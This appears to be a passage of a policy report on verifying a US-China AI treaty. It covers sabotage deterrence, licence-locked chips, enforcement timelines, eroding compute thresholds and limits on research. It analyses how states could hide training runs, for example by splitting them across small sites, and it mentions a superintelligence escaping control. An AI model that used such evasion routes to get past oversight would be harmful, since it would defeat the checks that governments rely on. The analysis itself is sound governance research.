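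**Sabotage may not deter a determined state.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). If so, the state may as well try. Iklé's objection to restorative measures applies here, because sabotage takes away the forbidden gain but adds little punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even when it fails to deter. The racing state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That would gain time, but it falls short of the mutual restraint in the fourth premise.

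**Escalation is the most serious risk.** Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence, because they see the bid for total dominance as the aggression. A government whose data centre had just been blown up would probably not accept that description. AI Frontiers describes how each side might strike first for fear that the other will.

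*Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals will be left with only the threat of missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But a laboratory that a rival can easily sabotage may also be easy for a criminal group or a third country to steal from. Governments would have to leave their most valuable models exposed, which few security officials would accept.

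Other researchers at RAND want to reduce the pressure to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making a country's AI industry more resilient, so that its government would have less reason to panic if a rival pulled ahead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint and assurance as well as resilience. These measures make sense against a rival's temporary lead, but they offer much less protection if the first superintelligence escapes everyone's control.

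### Chips that need permission to run

A treaty could avoid some of this danger if its members could stop forbidden computation without attacking a data centre. Engineers could build chips that run only with a valid licence, a short message signed with a secret cryptographic key. The licence would expire after a set time or number of operations, and the chip would stop unless it received a new one. With remote shutdown, by contrast, the chip keeps running until someone orders it to stop.

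Expiring licences are harder to evade than shutdown orders, which an owner could block by cutting the chip's connection. But each licence must allow only a small amount of computation. A licence for 10²⁰ FLOP would last one H100 almost three days at the useful speed assumed earlier. A thousand chips with such licences could perform 10²³ FLOP before they needed new ones, but 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips in large clusters would therefore need much smaller licences, renewed perhaps several times a day. A fault in the licensing system could then shut down lawful services within hours.

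Scher and colleagues mention three such options but do not include them in their draft. American and Chinese officials could install shutdown switches in each other's clusters that would let either side permanently disable the chips. New chips could require licences from several parties. Or both countries could place important hardware in a third country, which could confiscate it if one of them left the treaty.

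Researchers at RAND worry that enforcement built into hardware would concentrate power. Whoever held the keys could threaten to switch off another country's hospitals, banks and armed forces over a trade dispute, or use the system at home against companies and political opponents. A thief with the keys could do the same. Approval by several parties is one safeguard, and its value depends on how many of them must agree:

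| Who must approve licences for American chips | Who could stop them against Washington's will |
|---|---|
| The United States alone | Nobody |
| The United States and China | China alone |
| Any two of the United States, China and a neutral body | China and the neutral body together |

The first arrangement provides no enforcement, and the second would give Beijing a veto over the American AI industry. The third prevents either rival from acting alone, but it makes the neutral body the judge of every serious dispute. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to settle who decides whether a state has broken the treaty before they could agree on the keys. Spreading the deciding votes among several neutral bodies would make bribery or infiltration less likely to succeed, but it would also slow the response to a violation.

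Such locks also wouldn't help soon, because existing chips don't have them. A government that makes its own chips could build some without the lock, so inspectors would still have to monitor the factories.

### From alert to response in Texas

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to declare any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company in Texas starts an undeclared run on 5,900 H100s that would cross the threshold on day 49. The timeline below takes its deadlines for explanations and inspections from the draft treaty, and its 30-day period before sanctions from the Iran deal. The other delays are invented. The last column shows the same run on 100,000 chips.

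| Day | What happens | Progress with 5,900 chips | Progress with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Power readings raise an alarm | 4% | 69% |
| 3 | China asks for an explanation | 6% | Finished |
| 8 | The American reply is due, and China asks for an inspection | 16% | Finished |
| 9 | Inspectors enter the site | 18% | Finished |
| 14 | They report one large run, and China starts the sanctions clock | 29% | Finished |
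| 44 | Sanctions begin | 90% | Finished |

If the run uses 5,900 chips, the inspectors report it 35 days before it would end. The company has not yet exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, so it can argue that it meant to stop before reaching that level. Washington can still order the company to pause, declare the run and accept monitoring before continuing, and the two governments don't have to agree on what the company intended. China then gets the warning the agreement promised, though late, and can ask for more frequent inspections of the company's other sites.

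If Washington refuses, China's next steps depend on how much it fears the model. China can immediately stop declaring its own large runs. Sanctions would begin only five days before the U.S. run crossed the threshold, so they would mainly punish the violation rather than prevent it. A cyberattack might stop the run sooner, but threatening one over a missing declaration would be disproportionate, and Washington probably wouldn't believe the threat.

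If 100,000 chips were involved, a response would have to begin within hours of the alarm to be in time, before anyone knew whether the alarm was genuine. The automatic pause suggested earlier could work if it began immediately and lasted a day while inspectors checked the site.

Such a rule might be less disruptive than it seems. At the earlier rate of 60 false alarms a year across 100 data centres, one-day pauses would take up 60 of 36,500 operating days, or about 0.16%. Pausing each site for the 12 days between the alarm and the inspectors' report would raise this to about 2%. Even one-day pauses, however, could be a heavy burden on a company whose site keeps raising alarms. If a government told a company to ignore the pause, the rival government would learn within a day that it faced an open refusal and not a faulty meter.

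## How long limits would hold as AI improves

A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may not stay useful for long. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model in a treaty's first year may miss some by its third.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better software is one reason a limit on training compute would weaken over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. If a new method halves the compute needed, a run just below the threshold can produce a model that used to require nearly twice the threshold. Better data may matter more than better algorithms. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled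 model, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of the original's training compute.

Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference compute is worth about five times as much training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, do not include inference compute.

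This route has limits. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, and that extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Also, if each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. *The Closing Window* adds that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But inference is easier than training to spread over many buildings.

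Training can be spread out too. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish training across several clusters from training on volunteers' computers, and warn that both make training harder to detect and shut down. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a state determined to cheat could easily afford to split a run between 20 data centres, even if this cost 30% more. If the extra money went on chips, a run that needed 10,000 H100s at one site would need 650 at each of the 20, and each site would draw less than a megawatt.

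*The Closing Window* suggests limiting how much memory unmonitored clusters can have, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic produced by a training run spread across many sites. A capable state might disguise that traffic, but if it used 20 secret sites, staff at any of them might reveal the run.

### How fast the compute needed is falling

Estimates of software progress vary enormously:

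| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) | About 3.5 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Median of about 10 times, range of 2 to 400 |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI, February 2026 | About 10 times, probably between 2 and 50 |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | About 60 times |

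The estimates differ so much because researchers know the training compute of few models and often fit a trend to a handful of points. Ho admits that one of his earlier papers wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good software, which may have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, although developers now do much of their work at that stage.

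Small hidden sites might benefit less from algorithmic progress than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important innovations save more compute in larger runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the threshold for the draft treaty's ban, so this is weak evidence about the runs a treaty would cover.

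AI may now be speeding up the decline. METR, which evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

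In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that software must be improving by more than the overall figure suggests, because growth in training compute has not sped up to match. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates that gains from better methods are growing perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If the compute needed would otherwise fall threefold a year, it would instead fall 16- to 27-fold a year.

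That would be alarming if it lasted, but the evidence covers one company over one year. IFP, an American think tank, noted that Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A July report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

### The enforcement breaking point

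Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which an enforcement method stops working its enforcement breaking point. Suppose that when a treaty begins, training an AI to have a dangerous ability takes 10,000 H100-equivalents running for a month. The table shows how many would be enough later, and when the number would fall to 16, the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

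| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 9.3 years |
| Threefold | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 | 5.9 years |
| Tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.8 years |

At the threefold rate, the task would need about 370 H100-equivalents after three years, drawing around 0.4 megawatts. That is far below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites can now reliably detect data centres. Even at the twofold rate, the site would be well below that level. Inspectors would also have many more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

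The search for hidden sites would fail first, because inspectors can check known and newly made chips one by one however low the threshold falls. If they track all new chips, a state that cheats has only the chips it hid at the start, but those become more useful every year. A state that kept back 370 H100s when it signed could do little with them at first, but three years later they would be enough. For a treaty meant to last three years, inspectors would have to find sites of that size at the outset, while they still look harmless.

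An agreement to declare large training runs should remain useful for longer than a ban. Its purpose is to show each government its rival's biggest projects, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest runs is growing about fivefold a year. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still cover those runs, along with a lot of less important work. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above that level by the end of 2028. The two governments might want to raise the threshold for declarations to keep the paperwork manageable, whereas they would have to lower the threshold for a ban.

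### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

How long an unchanged ban works depends on its safety margin, the ratio of the compute at which danger begins to the compute at which the ban begins. If today's methods would produce a dangerous model at 10²⁶ FLOP and the ban begins at 10²⁴, the margin is 100. If the compute needed to produce a dangerous model falls by a factor of *r* each year, a ban with margin *M* lasts log *M* ÷ log *r* years.

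| Yearly fall in compute needed | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years |
| Sixteenfold | 10 months | 1.7 years |

Nobody knows the real margin, which is one reason Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling. Their draft also lets the parties change the thresholds after the treaty takes effect. To keep up with threefold annual progress, they would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in just over four years. A run of that size takes ten H100s about a month, so the ban would affect many university laboratories.

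Frequent reviews limit how outdated the threshold becomes between changes. At the threefold rate, a threshold that was right when set is 1.7 times too high after six months and three times too high after a year. At the tenfold rate, it is 3.2 times too high after six months and ten times too high after a year. Negotiators could allow for this by setting each new threshold lower than the evidence requires at the time.

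The reviewers would need good evidence, and companies may refuse to share it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic would have even more reason to withhold such evidence from a panel that included Chinese experts.

IFP proposes a different trigger. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and how much is too much. Past that point, they would encourage companies to move chips and staff to applications or safety work. This would address one cause of the limits' erosion while leaving other AI work alone. But inspectors would have to know what a company was researching, which is much harder to establish than how many operations its chips performed.

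### What to do first if states join in stages

Entering an agreement in stages gives governments time to test monitoring before they accept tight limits, but it also gives them time to prepare to cheat. *The Closing Window* warns that a state which expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and a slow timetable with a published end point would encourage this.

The order of the stages therefore matters. *The Closing Window* sorts possible losses of government control by how hard they are to reverse. A refusal to accept inspectors is reversible, since a later government can admit them. The spread of untracked chips is difficult to reverse. Algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a method and a developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

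On this reasoning, the United States and China should register chips early, even if they postpone any limit on training. Registration costs companies little compared with a ban, and starting late would leave more chips to find. Limits on research would logically come early too, but they are probably the hardest part to negotiate.

### Limiting research itself

*The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify or support such limits. Eight target secret projects, including whistleblowing, interviews and sting operations. Twelve apply to known AI organisations, such as resident auditors and software that examines research code. Five check how declared chips are being used. The last three, which are more prevention than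 verification, aim to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

As a reason for pessimism, Scher also cites a study by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than 8 H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and the draft treaty would not require such a cluster to be in a monitored facility.

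**Small experiments are not always enough, however.** Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. A cheat might develop a method in secret and then want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. Inspectors could use software to compare the training code there with known methods and flag anything new. This would not stop a cheat that had enough hidden chips to do the training as well.

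A legal ban would also discourage most researchers and investors. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then with a tenth of the effort, the compute needed for a given task would fall about 1.1-fold a year instead of threefold. The task that needed 10,000 H100-equivalents would still need about 7,200 after three years, instead of 370. The guess is informal, though, and a law does little to deter a government that runs the secret project itself.

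**Research limits threaten scientific freedom.** Some of Scher's mechanisms would make scientists submit their plans before starting work and their results before publishing. The same method may improve both a medical model and a dangerous one, so a broad rule could block useful science. Supporters answer that the rules could cover only work that advances general-purpose AI. Research limits have precedents, since ethics boards already review research on human subjects and American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret by default. But nuclear weapon design began as secret government work, whereas AI researchers have long published openly. Scher's paper deliberately leaves open which research to ban, so it does not settle whether a narrow rule is possible.

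**Monitoring researchers could become a tool of repression.** Inspectors might oversee software on researchers' work computers, or require them to work in rooms where personal devices are forbidden. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers against political opponents. Suggested safeguards include automated checks that show people only suspected violations, and search warrants from an international judge the host country has accepted. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so monitoring might also involve fairly few people. These safeguards would still be weak protection in a country whose courts can't restrain its security services. Whistleblower channels carry much less of this risk, and governments could set them up quickly.

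If research were automated, inspectors could examine it more closely, because monitoring an AI system raises fewer objections than monitoring a person. But AI systems are easy to copy and don't talk to inspectors or former colleagues, so whistleblowing and interviews would lose much of their value.

### Who may change the rules, and when they end

If two thirds of the US Senate had to approve every change to a threshold, the threshold could be out of date before the vote. Scher and colleagues want to minimize the number of parties that must agree, so that their US-China council can act quickly, but either government could still block a change.

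The treaty could reverse the default, as the Iran deal did, by lowering the threshold by an agreed factor every six months unless both governments voted to keep it unchanged. Legislatures would approve the schedule once, along with a minimum below which the threshold could not fall without their consent. This would prevent deadlock from weakening the limit, but a schedule based on the wrong rate of progress could ban harmless work or miss dangerous work for some time.

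The draft treaty is meant to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. It matters who would decide when that point had been reached, because a state that expected to win a renewed race would have an interest in finding the technology safe, while its rival would have an interest in finding it dangerous.

Ending a ban suddenly would be risky. If methods had kept improving threefold a year for three years, a developer could restart with its old chips and get results that would have taken 27 times as much compute when the ban began. Raising the threshold in steps would spread out those gains and give testers time to examine each generation of models.

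A party that cheats has less to lose as a fixed term nears its end. The parties could reduce this problem by deciding on renewal well before the agreement expires, for example by extending a three-year term by one year every year.

Even a short agreement can be worthwhile if governments use the time. Two years might be enough to register most chips and build much of the monitoring that Harack and colleagues think would take one to three years of intense work. Laboratories could also use a pause to make their models safer. If neither happened, a two-year ban would mostly postpone the danger, and states that complied might lose skilled teams. A short agreement to declare training runs would be less risky, and what each government learned about its rival's programme would remain useful for a while after the agreement ended.

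In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of strategic missile launchers for five years. After the agreement expired in 1977, both said they would keep to its limits while they negotiated a replacement. But it limited launchers and not warheads, and both sides had been fitting several warheads to each missile, so their forces grew even though the number of launchers stayed within the limits.
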